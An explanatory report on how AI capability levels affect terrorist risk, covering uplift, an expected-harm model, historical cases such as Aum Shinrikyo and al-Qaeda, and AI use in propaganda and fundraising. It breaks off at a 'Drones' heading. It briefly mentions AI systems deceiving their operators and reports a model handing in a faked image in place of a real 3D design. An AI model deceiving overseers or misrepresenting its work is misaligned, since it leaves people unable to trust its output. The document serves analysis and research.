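# Terrorism and advanced AI: how the threat changes from narrow tools to superintelligence

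## What are the levels of AI capability, and how is terrorist risk measured?

Terrorism is the use or threat of violence, outside regular warfare, to frighten a wide audience and advance a political, religious or other cause. Artificial intelligence (AI) is computer technology that does work that normally needs human intelligence. Researchers study the two together because AI may give small groups abilities that once belonged to states or trained specialists. The size of that danger depends on how capable the AI is and which part of an attack it makes easier.

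*Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024) gives roughly this definition of terrorism, which it takes from the scholar Alex Schmid. There are many others, and governments and scholars still disagree about whether attacks on soldiers can count and whether a state can commit terrorism. In the paper's definition, the victims are "typically" civilians, so attacks on soldiers are not ruled out. The term "non-state actor" avoids part of this dispute. It means a person or group that acts without a government's authority, and in work on AI risk it usually means one that uses or plans violence. A drug cartel with armed drones is a non-state actor even if it only wants money.

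### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as recognising faces, translating text or steering a drone. A general-purpose model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, handles many kinds of task. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match skilled people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

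The borders between these categories are vague. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) tried to define them more exactly in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI". Their scale rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and on generality, meaning how many tasks it does that well. The examples below are theirs and date from 2023.

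| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
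| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system at level 2 would satisfy many definitions of AGI. OpenAI's definition, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, is closer to level 4. Two people can therefore agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Superintelligence, a general system at level 5, only has to outperform everyone by some margin, however small. Many of the more alarming arguments about superintelligence depend on the stronger condition that it "far exceeds" everyone.

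Morris and colleagues also leave physical skill out of the requirements, so a system could reach the top of the scale without being able to lift a box. This is a large omission for terrorism, since somebody has to obtain materials, build something and get it to a target.

A general system's level is based on its performance on most tasks, so it may be much better or much worse at any particular one. Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which systems gain skills could matter for safety, for example if a system becomes strong in chemical engineering before it becomes strong in ethical reasoning. A terrorist group therefore does not need human-level AI if a less capable model is good at the skills the group lacks. Morris and colleagues expect misuse by people to be the main source of risk below the Expert level, and most worries about systems that deceive their operators to arise at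 Virtuoso and above.

This unevenness has led some researchers away from single levels. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose scoring a system on each of ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. They compare the system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, whereas Morris and colleagues compare it with adults who already have the skill in question, a far higher standard for specialist work. Burnell and colleagues do not think existing tests can measure all these faculties reliably. The gaps in testing are widest for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

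### Where the models of December 2026 stand

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is one of several partial measures of AI capability. It tests AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 real freelance projects that together took professionals more than 6,000 hours, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

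When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 41.3%, about twice the 20.8% scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If two equally skilled freelancers did the same projects, each would match or beat the other at least half the time. An average professional would therefore score nearer 50% than 100%, which puts Fable 5.2 closer to human parity than its score suggests.

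The failures can be odd. When asked to redesign a bathroom, the earlier model GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture faked with an image generator, but the underlying 3D model was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents could finish in minutes some coding and digital art tasks that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

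METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models can complete tasks of about one working week, that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and that results are weaker where the work calls for judgment. The measure suits programming better than work in general. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer.

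Models do worse when they are judged by harder standards. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Yet Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before its release, Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. The strongest models of December 2026 therefore outperform most experts in parts of mathematics and science but do worse than an ordinary professional at much other work. They fall short of human-level AI, though by much less than a year earlier.

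### Uplift, and who controls the model

Researchers describe how much an AI system would help a terrorist in terms of uplift, which is what a person can do with the system beyond what they could do with other available sources. None of the scores above measures this. Uplift depends on the user, the task and the other sources available, so a model has no single uplift value. For example, a chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook gives almost no uplift to anyone who can borrow the book. A chatbot that works out why a beginner's experiment failed may give that beginner a great deal of uplift but give a trained chemist none.

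A plotter's use of a chatbot does not by itself show uplift, because the plotter might have managed just as well without it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 review by David Wells, who found no publicly known terrorist case in which generative AI had supplied something difficult to get elsewhere. Experiments that try to measure uplift directly have so far given conflicting results.

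The risk also depends on who controls the model. People can use a closed model only through its provider, which can monitor their use and cut them off. For Fable 5.2, a closed model, Anthropic by default keeps users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring and automatically passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. Organisations can apply for vetted access to Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer of these restrictions. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then restored it.

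Measures of this kind, together with a model's trained refusals, are called safeguards. They work imperfectly even on closed models. Most become ineffective on an open-weight model, because the developer publishes it as a file that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter. The developer cannot recall the file or see what users do with it. A provider may still be able to correct a dangerous ability in a closed model, but once an open-weight model has that ability, it stays available permanently. The risk therefore depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

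### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey and colleagues set out to learn whether wars outside the great powers, including civil wars and proxy wars, make catastrophic terrorism worse as AI advances. They had reason to look there: roughly nine in ten terrorist attacks, and 98% of deaths from terrorism, occur in countries in conflict. They split the danger into three factors, a standard step in risk assessment:

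Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try to carry out a catastrophic attack. The success rate is the probability that an attempt works. Severity is the harm a successful attack does. Kempkey and colleagues ask how three pathways might change each factor.

Fighters can leave a war zone with practical skills that can't be downloaded, such as how to use a weapon under real conditions and get past countermeasures. Kempkey and colleagues expect this to raise the success rate above all, since training improves execution but does little to change motivation. They have good evidence that these skills spread, but little evidence that AI spreads with them, because the transfers so far have been of human know-how. Even the well-known example of cartel members who reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn drone warfare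 is uncertain support, because cartel drone attacks in Mexico had already climbed from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before the reported infiltration.

AI can also help someone plan an attack. An AI model can adapt its advice and answer follow-up questions, which a manual cannot do, and it involves no second person. Each conversation with a human mentor risks exposing the plot to an informant. AI advice could therefore lead people to attempt attacks they would otherwise never have tried, and improve the plans of those who would have tried anyway. Kempkey and colleagues think the effect on severity is smaller, because a plotter must still acquire materials, build something and avoid detection. They add that AI agents could narrow that gap later.

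The most speculative pathway is coordination between groups. Iran built its network of allied armed groups over four decades by providing training, equipment and money, and AI might shorten such work by handling communication and logistics. Kempkey and colleagues know of no case in which AI has enabled an alliance that was previously impossible.

The table gives their judgments on whether each factor will rise, first in the near term and then in a future with more advanced AI.

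| Pathway | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from conflict zones | Unlikely, then still unlikely | Likely, then highly likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-assisted planning | Realistic possibility, then likely | Realistic possibility, then likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-enabled coordination | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Low |

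The wording comes from a yardstick that British intelligence analysts use, in which "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50%, "likely" 55 to 75% and "highly likely" 80 to 90%. Each range gives the probability that a factor increases by any amount, and Kempkey and colleagues warn against reading large effects into it. Every judgement also assumes that these groups get access to sufficiently capable AI. With those caveats, they judge it likely that more conflict raises the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. They add that the true effect could be smaller, or much larger, particularly for biological attacks.

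The missing sizes matter a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose non-state actors make 20 attempts at a catastrophic attack in a decade, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and a success kills 1,000 people. Expected deaths are 20 × 0.05 × 1,000, or 1,000. If AI doubles the attempts and triples the success rate, expected deaths rise to 40 × 0.15 × 1,000, or 6,000. If AI instead makes each successful attack 100 times deadlier without changing the number of attempts or the success rate, they rise to 100,000.

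An analyst who works from arrests and court records sees attempts and failures, and in this example would report a serious but familiar problem that had grown sixfold. A specialist in mass-casualty weapons (those able to kill very many people at once, especially biological, chemical and nuclear ones) would look at severity and could reach a figure more than sixteen times higher, even if the two agreed on every fact. The specialist need not think the deadlier outcome is probable. A 5% chance of the hundredfold rise, with a 95% chance of no change, gives 5,950 expected deaths, almost the same as the certain sixfold increase.

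The factors can also change in opposite directions. If AI draws in more plotters who are less able, attempts might double while the success rate halves. Expected deaths would stay at 1,000, but police would have twice as many attempts to deal with. An analyst would then see a worsening threat when counting only plots, but no change when counting only deaths.

Experience is a limited guide to terrorist risk. If terrorists make 20 independent attempts in a decade, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That chance is the same whether a successful attack would kill 1,000 people or 100,000.

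## What has kept most terrorist attacks small?

Most terrorist attacks kill few people or none. Such counts usually come from the Global Terrorism Database, which is compiled largely from news reports by START, a research centre at the University of Maryland. *50 Years of Mass-Fatality Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2021) sorts 168,003 attacks from 1970 to 2019 by number of deaths, leaving out ambiguous cases and attacks sponsored by states.

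| Deaths in the attack | Number of attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85,225 | 50.73% |
| 1 to 10 | 67,356 | 40.10% |
| 11 to 50 | 5,791 | 3.45% |
| 51 to 100 | 405 | 0.24% |
| More than 100 | 149 | 0.09% |
| Unknown | 9,077 | 5.40% |

About one attack in 1,100 killed more than 100 people. There were 149 such attacks, or roughly three a year worldwide. Bombings and armed assaults account for 89 of them, and most of the others were hostage incidents or combined several methods.

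Rare large attacks cause much of the harm. Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues (2014), in *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks*, studied attacks by known groups up to 2011. Those that killed 21 or more people made up 3.5% of the total and caused half of all deaths. Death tolls roughly follow a power law, so the average is a poor guide to the worst case. In a power law, each tenfold increase in deaths makes attacks rarer by about the same factor. In the table, 6,345 attacks killed more than 10 people and 149 killed more than 100, a factor of about 43. If the same factor applied between 100 and 1,000 deaths, the 50 years covered by the table would have included three or four attacks that killed more than 1,000 people.

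Recent years fit the pattern. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), which uses a different database, counts 5,582 deaths from 2,944 attacks in 2025, just under two per attack. Only one attack that year killed more than 100 people, compared with five in 2024. The deadliest attack of 2023 killed more than 1,100.

Unconventional weapons have killed far fewer people than bombs and guns. In *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found 565 events involving violent non-state actors from 1990 to 2020, including plans and threats. Together they killed 980 people, fewer than the worst single attack of 2023. Biological weapons killed 19, and radiological and nuclear weapons killed nobody.

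Four limits explain much of why most terrorist attacks have stayed small. Few groups want to kill large numbers of people indiscriminately, and few have the expertise to do it. An ambitious plot also needs people who can keep a secret and materials that may be hard to get without attracting attention.

### Motive

Terrorists usually want to influence an audience, and often to govern it. Kallenborn and Ackerman ask in *Existential Terrorism* (2023) what cause a group could serve by destroying itself, its supporters and the society it hopes to change. A group can lose support even through ordinary killing. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that jihadist groups in sub-Saharan Africa have been attacking civilians less as they try to win over people in territory they have recently taken. In Burkina Faso, civilian casualties from terrorism fell by 84% in 2025, although the average attack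 there became deadlier.

This restraint seems weaker than it was. In the news article *How Many Die in a Typical Terror Attack?*, Erin Miller, who manages the Global Terrorism Database, recalls that groups in the 1970s and 1980s emphasized symbolic attacks more and would phone in a warning. The article contrasts them with Islamic State and Boko Haram, which set out to kill. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) reports that plots to kill or injure at least four people are now the most common kind in the United States. But a person who wants to kill a dozen people may not want to kill a million, and attack records do not reveal how many groups would use a weapon that could kill that many if they had one.

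Kallenborn and Ackerman consider the extreme case, in which a group wants to end humanity or at least civilisation. They think three ideologies could lead there:

- **Cathartic utopianism** is the belief that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin. Many people who believe this are content to wait for God or some other outside force to act. The danger comes from those who think they must do it themselves.
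- **Extreme environmentalism**, in this sense, is the belief that humanity or its civilisation must go so that the rest of nature can flourish.
- **Strong negative utilitarianism** is a position in moral philosophy that puts the reduction of suffering above everything else. Taken literally, it could make ending all human life an act of kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it.

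An ideology can also rule out some methods. The radical environmental group RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a chosen few, so it needed the planet to stay habitable.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want everyone dead. They take comfort from how little one person can do alone. A plot that needs several people generally needs them all to share the aim, which is a hard condition to meet. People join violent groups because of a relative, a lover or a taste for excitement, but those reasons are unlikely to persuade them to accept the death of everyone they know. A shared ideology might, but few ideologies call for everyone's death. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three pathways by which terrorists could still cause harm on this scale, but judge the probability extremely low in the near to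 medium term.

The argument is much weaker for attacks that would kill thousands of outsiders and leave the group's own community unharmed. Al-Qaeda's leaders had no difficulty justifying such attacks. The argument also depends on how many people a plot needs, and that number could fall if AI can replace some of them.

### Expertise

Knowledge of a weapon can be written or tacit. Written knowledge can be copied from a book, a paper or a website. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, often alongside someone who already has it, and even an expert may struggle to put it into words. For example, a person could memorise a surgical textbook and still be unable to operate.

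The balance between the two differs from weapon to weapon. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said at the launch of a study he led on the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The death tolls in the data of Tin, Cheng and colleagues are consistent with this, since chemical events killed about 15 times as many people on average as biological ones. But the ratio is only weak evidence about skill, because the data include threats and plans, and chemical events range from simple poisonings to nerve agents.

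Practice also takes time and gives other people a chance to notice. START's *More plot participants, greater rate of attack success* reports that 68% of US plots with no more than two known preparatory acts succeeded, compared with 23.5% of those with more than ten. Part of this gap may exist because investigators can learn far more about the preparations for a plot they have been watching.

Groups can nevertheless improve. Martens and colleagues found that the attacks leading up to a highly lethal one tended to become more frequent. These attacks also tended to become slightly less deadly at first, then deadlier. Their possible explanations include growing skill and the idea that killing makes further killing easier.

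### People

A terrorist group has to find recruits, decide whom to trust and make sure members do what the leaders want. Shapiro, in *The terrorist's dilemma*, examines how the tools leaders use to monitor and discipline members can create weaknesses for governments to exploit. Reports and receipts help a leader control the group, but they are also evidence against it. It is safer for the leader to avoid all contact with members, but then he or she cannot tell whether anyone is doing the work.

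Informants make this problem worse. Jensen and colleagues examined 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes and plots in the United States between 1990 and 2021 and found that 70% of plots failed. Informants and tips from bystanders each reduced the likelihood of success by more than 90%. The success rate fell from 48.4% in the 1990s to 25.4% in the most recent decade of the data.

Many plots are discovered as soon as the plotters talk about them. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 plots since 1993, only 15 of which succeeded completely. In 61 of the 114 cases with enough information, the authorities learned of the plot when its members first communicated their intentions. Some of these plots might have come to nothing anyway. The authorities let 12 of them continue until the last moment, and in most of those 12, undercover officers supplied fake weapons,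 a practice that has drawn accusations of entrapment. The high failure rate therefore partly reflects plots that the police helped advance.

Studies disagree on whether terrorists do better alone. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that lone attackers in the West were three times as likely to carry out an attack as groups of two or more. But START's study of preparatory acts in the United States found that half of the plots with one participant succeeded, compared with 73% of those with four or more.

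Some of the conflict comes from definitions. In its study of jihadist plots, START found that 63.2% of actual or possible "lone wolves" had some success. But its definition of a true lone wolf excludes anyone who met a supposed fellow believer face to face, and many of those supposed believers were informants. The category therefore leaves out many of the loners whom the police caught. The records may also miss loners who give up without telling anybody. The findings are compatible if helpers make an attack easier to carry out but also easier to discover.

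### Materials

A plot can also fail because its members cannot get what they need. Jensen and colleagues found that plots were close to ten times more likely to succeed if a perpetrator acquired a weapon, and significantly less likely if the weapon was hard to get. Laws and licences work partly by making these things scarce and partly by forcing buyers to deal with strangers who may ask questions.

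Researchers have proposed two lists of traits that make a technology attractive to terrorists. Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman's 2007 list forms the acronym MURDEROUS: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe (for the user). Audrey Kurth Cronin's more recent list has ten traits: accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective, multi-use, mature, commercially available and customisable.

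The lists overlap heavily, and destructive power is a small part of either. Most of the traits concern whether ordinary people can get a tool, use it and avoid being caught with it. This fits the long dominance of guns and bombs, and suggests that terrorists will usually prefer a cheap drone to an exotic weapon. But nobody has empirically validated either list. With nine or ten traits and no weights, an analyst can explain almost any choice after the fact. The lists also don't explain well the few groups that spent years on weapons that were neither simple nor reliable.

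### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of the four limits because it had much of what other groups lack. Its biological programme was poorly understood until Danzig, Sageman and colleagues drew on key insiders' accounts in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

The cult grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. He seems to have made the last change after Japan's 1990 election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

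Aum therefore had the motive and was willing to spend millions more on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

Aum Shinrikyo also had people who would keep a secret. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes. They had killed a member who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer for members' families, his wife and their one-year-old son, so they could not easily back out. Ordinary members helped to staff the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what they were making. This is a problem for Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument about shared aims, because a large project may need only a few people who believe in it if most of the workers do not know its purpose.

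Aum's biological programme still failed. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult released material in and around Tokyo several times, apparently without harming anyone. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves did not fall ill. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never obtained an organism that could cause harm.

Several weaknesses contributed. The lead scientist had studied viruses and lacked practical experience with bacteria. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared that investigators could trace an order, which worsened its shortage of materials. When police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not revive the biological work until 1992.

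Asahara's leadership did further damage. His whims set the organisation's priorities, and members were distracted by plasma guns, earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. According to Bleek, the cult also paid too little attention to technical difficulties and produced material by the ton without having shown that it worked. A sceptical colleague might have stopped this in an ordinary laboratory, but Aum's members had reason to fear disappointing Asahara.

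Police pressure explains much less of the failure. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, and officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack two years later.

Aum did better with chemical weapons, where its expertise matched the task. The member who led that work had a master's degree in organic chemistry. On 20 March 1995 the cult released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. Kallenborn and Ackerman put the death toll at 13. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*, citing the US State Department, puts it at 12 and adds that about 6,000 people sought medical attention. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* reports 5,500 injuries, based on the Global Terrorism Database. The attack terrified Japan, but it killed far fewer people than the worst attacks with bombs and guns.

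Scholars disagree about how reassuring Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons is. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argued that if a group with such resources, dedication and motivation failed, mass-casualty bioterrorism must be considerably harder than many had alleged. Bleek agrees that it is harder than popular accounts suggest, but blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task. A more disciplined group could avoid some of Aum's mistakes.

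Bleek also thinks that Aum would probably have failed even without its biggest mistake, because it faced several other obstacles. An adviser, human or artificial, would have had to help with most of those obstacles, and Asahara's followers would have had to take the advice.

### Al-Qaeda's weapons programme

Al-Qaeda, the other main case, supports a different explanation, that military action disrupted the group's work. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) describes a WMD programme that Osama bin Laden regarded as a religious duty. In the 1990s the group paid $1.5 million in Sudan for nuclear material. It later built laboratories in Afghanistan, recruited trained scientists and contacted retired Pakistani nuclear specialists. The American invasion of 2001 broke up this work, and later efforts by affiliates and supporters elsewhere did not produce a successful mass-casualty attack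 on the United States.

Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda had the will and the technical ability, but that relentless pressure from the United States and its allies stopped it. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, also gives most of the credit to American agencies, above all the CIA and the National Security Agency. Morell knew the intelligence well, but he was also judging his own agency's work. Albright (2002), in *Al Qaeda's Nuclear Program*, used documents from Afghanistan and found that the group had developed "only limited technological capabilities" there. He thought it would probably have obtained nuclear weapons eventually if it had kept its base.

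If Harmouch is right, the danger can rise without any new technology when governments turn their attention to other things. She cites a UN report of up to eight new al-Qaeda training camps in Afghanistan in 2024. She also cites Avril Haines, then the US intelligence director, who admitted that American agencies could collect less information there than when troops were present. But pressure from governments may not be the whole explanation, since the Aum cult worked for years in a rich country with little interference and still could not make a working biological weapon.

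## What do narrow AI tools add to terrorism?

Narrow AI tools can translate a speech, imitate a voice, generate a picture or help steer a drone. In July 2026 the German broadcaster DW reported that extremist groups had used AI mainly for propaganda over the previous three to four years. Some propagandists now use general-purpose models for these tasks, but translating a speech with a chatbot is a much narrower use than asking it how to plan an attack.

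### The forecasts of 2018 and 2021

The best-known early forecast is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues (2018). It considers only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. Its main argument is that attacks become cheaper if AI does work that used to need labour or expertise, so more people can carry them out, more often and against more targets. It also predicts attacks that people could not manage unaided, such as one with thousands of tiny drones. A University of Cambridge summary says the report foresaw rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse over the next decade, so that part of the forecast runs to 2028.

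*Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), a report by the United Nations' crime research institute (UNICRI) and its counter-terrorism centre (UNCCT), found no clear evidence that any terrorist organisation had used AI directly, for example to improve an attack. All 27 experts surveyed for the report thought terrorist use of AI was at least somewhat likely.

The experts then rated three fictional scenarios from 0 (unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Passports with AI-blended photographs scored 3.8, a cyberattack on a vaccine programme 3.1, and an assassination by drones with face recognition 2.8. The scenarios had no deadline, so no event could prove these scores wrong.

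The more specific forecasts are easier to check.

| Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Propagandists will use synthetic images, voices and video | Came true |
| Software will tailor propaganda to individual people | Unproven, though automatic translation is in use |
| Non-state groups will make more use of drones | Came true, mostly with human pilots |
| Terrorists will use drones that choose their own targets | No confirmed case |
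| Terrorists will attack with self-driving cars | No confirmed case |
| Terrorists will raise money with cloned voices or AI trading | Unproven |

The self-driving car is the clearest example so far of a predicted terrorist use of AI that has not happened. UNICRI and UNCCT pointed to a car that Islamic State (IS) tested in 2016, but a person drove it by remote control. They also cited two IS supporters whom British prosecutors accused in 2018 of planning to use a driverless car. Both organizations saw an obstacle in such cars' safety features, which are meant to prevent collisions with pedestrians.

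### Propaganda

Terrorist groups and their supporters began offering guides and training on AI within about a year of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A 2023 guide showed IS supporters how to use AI tools without exposing themselves. ADF (2026), a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, attributes the guide to IS itself, while GNET, an academic network that studies extremism and technology, attributes it to an unofficial pro-IS media house. Also in 2023, IS Khorasan, the IS branch based in Afghanistan, issued AI-powered courses for propagandists. In February 2024, a media group linked to al-Qaeda announced an AI workshop.

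Terrorist groups soon used AI to produce finished propaganda. IS Khorasan used AI-generated news bulletins to claim high-profile attacks in March and May 2024, according to another GNET article. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes synthetic presenters who read IS news in several languages, in the style of CNN or Al Jazeera. *Making nightmares into reality* (Klepper, 2025) reports that IS has also faked recordings of its leaders reciting scripture and used AI to translate messages quickly.

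CREST attributes the synthetic presenters to an IS media division, but GNET found that most AI material came from supporters rather than official IS accounts. A lone supporter with no studio and no second language gains much more from AI than IS does. IS was already making polished videos in several languages a decade ago, with human crews and translators, so AI mainly saves it time and money.

Far-right networks use the same tools. In July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England. Less than three hours later, an account on X posted an AI-generated image of men in traditional Muslim dress with knives, outside Parliament beside a crying child. The post received about 900,000 views, according to CREST. Other people used AI to generate xenophobic songs and posters for protests. Riots followed in several English towns, but false claims about the killer were also spreading as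 ordinary text, so it is hard to isolate the effect of AI images.

Jihadist material also draws many views. Researchers at ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, found 150 TikTok videos they call "Slop Jihad", after the slang term for low-quality AI-generated content. The videos came from 71 accounts and had more than 5.4 million views, an average of about 36,000 per video. Some of the producers supported IS or al-Qaeda, but others belonged to an online subculture fascinated by mass killers.

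None of these numbers measures whether anyone changed their mind. A view may come from a supporter, a critic, a researcher or a bot. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism linked the 57,000 views of one set of Southport posters to coordinated bot networks. Klepper reports that violent groups used fake images of the Israel-Hamas war to recruit, but gives no estimate of how many people joined because of them. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to compare people who saw AI propaganda with similar people who saw human-made propaganda or none.

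UNICRI and UNCCT describe a fraud experiment that gives a rough idea of what automation can do. An AI system and a person competed by sending deceptive messages on Twitter.

| Sender | People messaged | People fooled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 819 | 275 | 34% |
| Person | 129 | 49 | 38% |

Both worked for about two hours. The AI system's messages were slightly less convincing, but it fooled more than five times as many people because it sent them much faster. Falling for one message is a far smaller step than joining a violent group, but the AI system was also crude by 2026 standards. Propaganda that persuades almost nobody could still produce a few recruits if enough people see it.

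Some forecasters expected AI to help in a different way, by tailoring messages to individuals. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, warns of tailored messages in many languages. Translating a message adapts it to everyone who speaks a language, which is a much weaker form of tailoring than writing it around one person's grievances.

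### What a group can lose by using AI

Using AI might hurt a propagandist through "authenticity depletion", the gradual loss of trust in a group's material once the audience knows that any of it may be fake. For example, a recording of a leader used to be some evidence that he was alive and in charge. If IS fakes its leaders' voices, even its supporters have less reason to believe the next recording. People could also doubt genuine footage of an attack, which a group needs them to believe if it wants to frighten them.

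"Legitimacy hazard" is the danger that using AI will damage a group's claim to authority. A movement that says it follows God's law more strictly than its rivals may look hypocritical if its supporters think synthetic images break that law. GNET mentions religious objections to AI among IS supporters, and IS Khorasan was sceptical of the technology at first.

These drawbacks are plausible, but nobody has shown that they are large. IS Khorasan now tells readers of its magazine to use AI "responsibly", meaning they should use chatbots for research and propaganda without giving away sensitive information. The group has evidently decided that the benefits are worth the risk. It also has some protection when unofficial supporters publish a clumsy fake, because the leadership can disown it.

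### Fundraising and fraud

Criminals had already shown how a cloned voice could raise money. In 2019 a fraudster phoned the head of a British company, used AI to sound like his boss at the parent company, and asked him to send $244,000 to a supplier. UNICRI and UNCCT thought terrorists might copy the method or use AI to trade cryptocurrencies, although they noted that trading bots had not had major success and that volatile prices would deter groups.

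The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, published a fuller study in February 2026, Blazakis's *Terrorist Financing in the Age of Large Language Models*. Blazakis argues that AI could be a "force multiplier" for fundraising because appeals for money depend on persuasion. A group could use it to write a different appeal for each audience, or to invent a convincing history for a sham charity. AI could also help indirectly, by making it easier to commit fraud and theft or to hide where money came from.

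There is little evidence yet that terrorists use AI for illicit finance. Blazakis found that confirmed public cases of direct use "remain limited" and presented his recommendations as preparation for a future problem. His better-documented examples involve hackers working for two states, North Korea and Iran. He calls AI an evolution in illicit finance rather than a revolution, comparable to crowdfunding or prepaid cards but with greater scale and sophistication.

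Blazakis also sent two openly improper requests to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, one for material to raise money for Hamas and one about laundering drug money. All three refused both, so the most basic safeguards worked, but real fundraisers are unlikely to tell a model that the money is for Hamas.

*Agentic Smurfing* (Alexe, 2026) makes the stronger claim that by late 2025 IS Khorasan and fundraising networks linked to Hamas had begun to move cryptocurrency in more automated, high-frequency patterns. "Smurfing" means splitting a large sum into many small transfers so that none attracts attention. Even if Alexe is right about these patterns, they alone do not show that the groups used AI, because a simple program can also make frequent small transfers.

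Cryptocurrency has become more common in terrorist finance. *Terrorist Use of Hybrid Threat Finance Networks*, a July 2026 RUSI paper by Davis, drew on 1,150 records and found that groups add digital assets to older methods rather than replace them. They still use cash, banks and hawala, an informal system in which trusted brokers settle payments between themselves. This partly supports the 2021 worry about cryptocurrency, but provides little evidence about AI.

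### Drones

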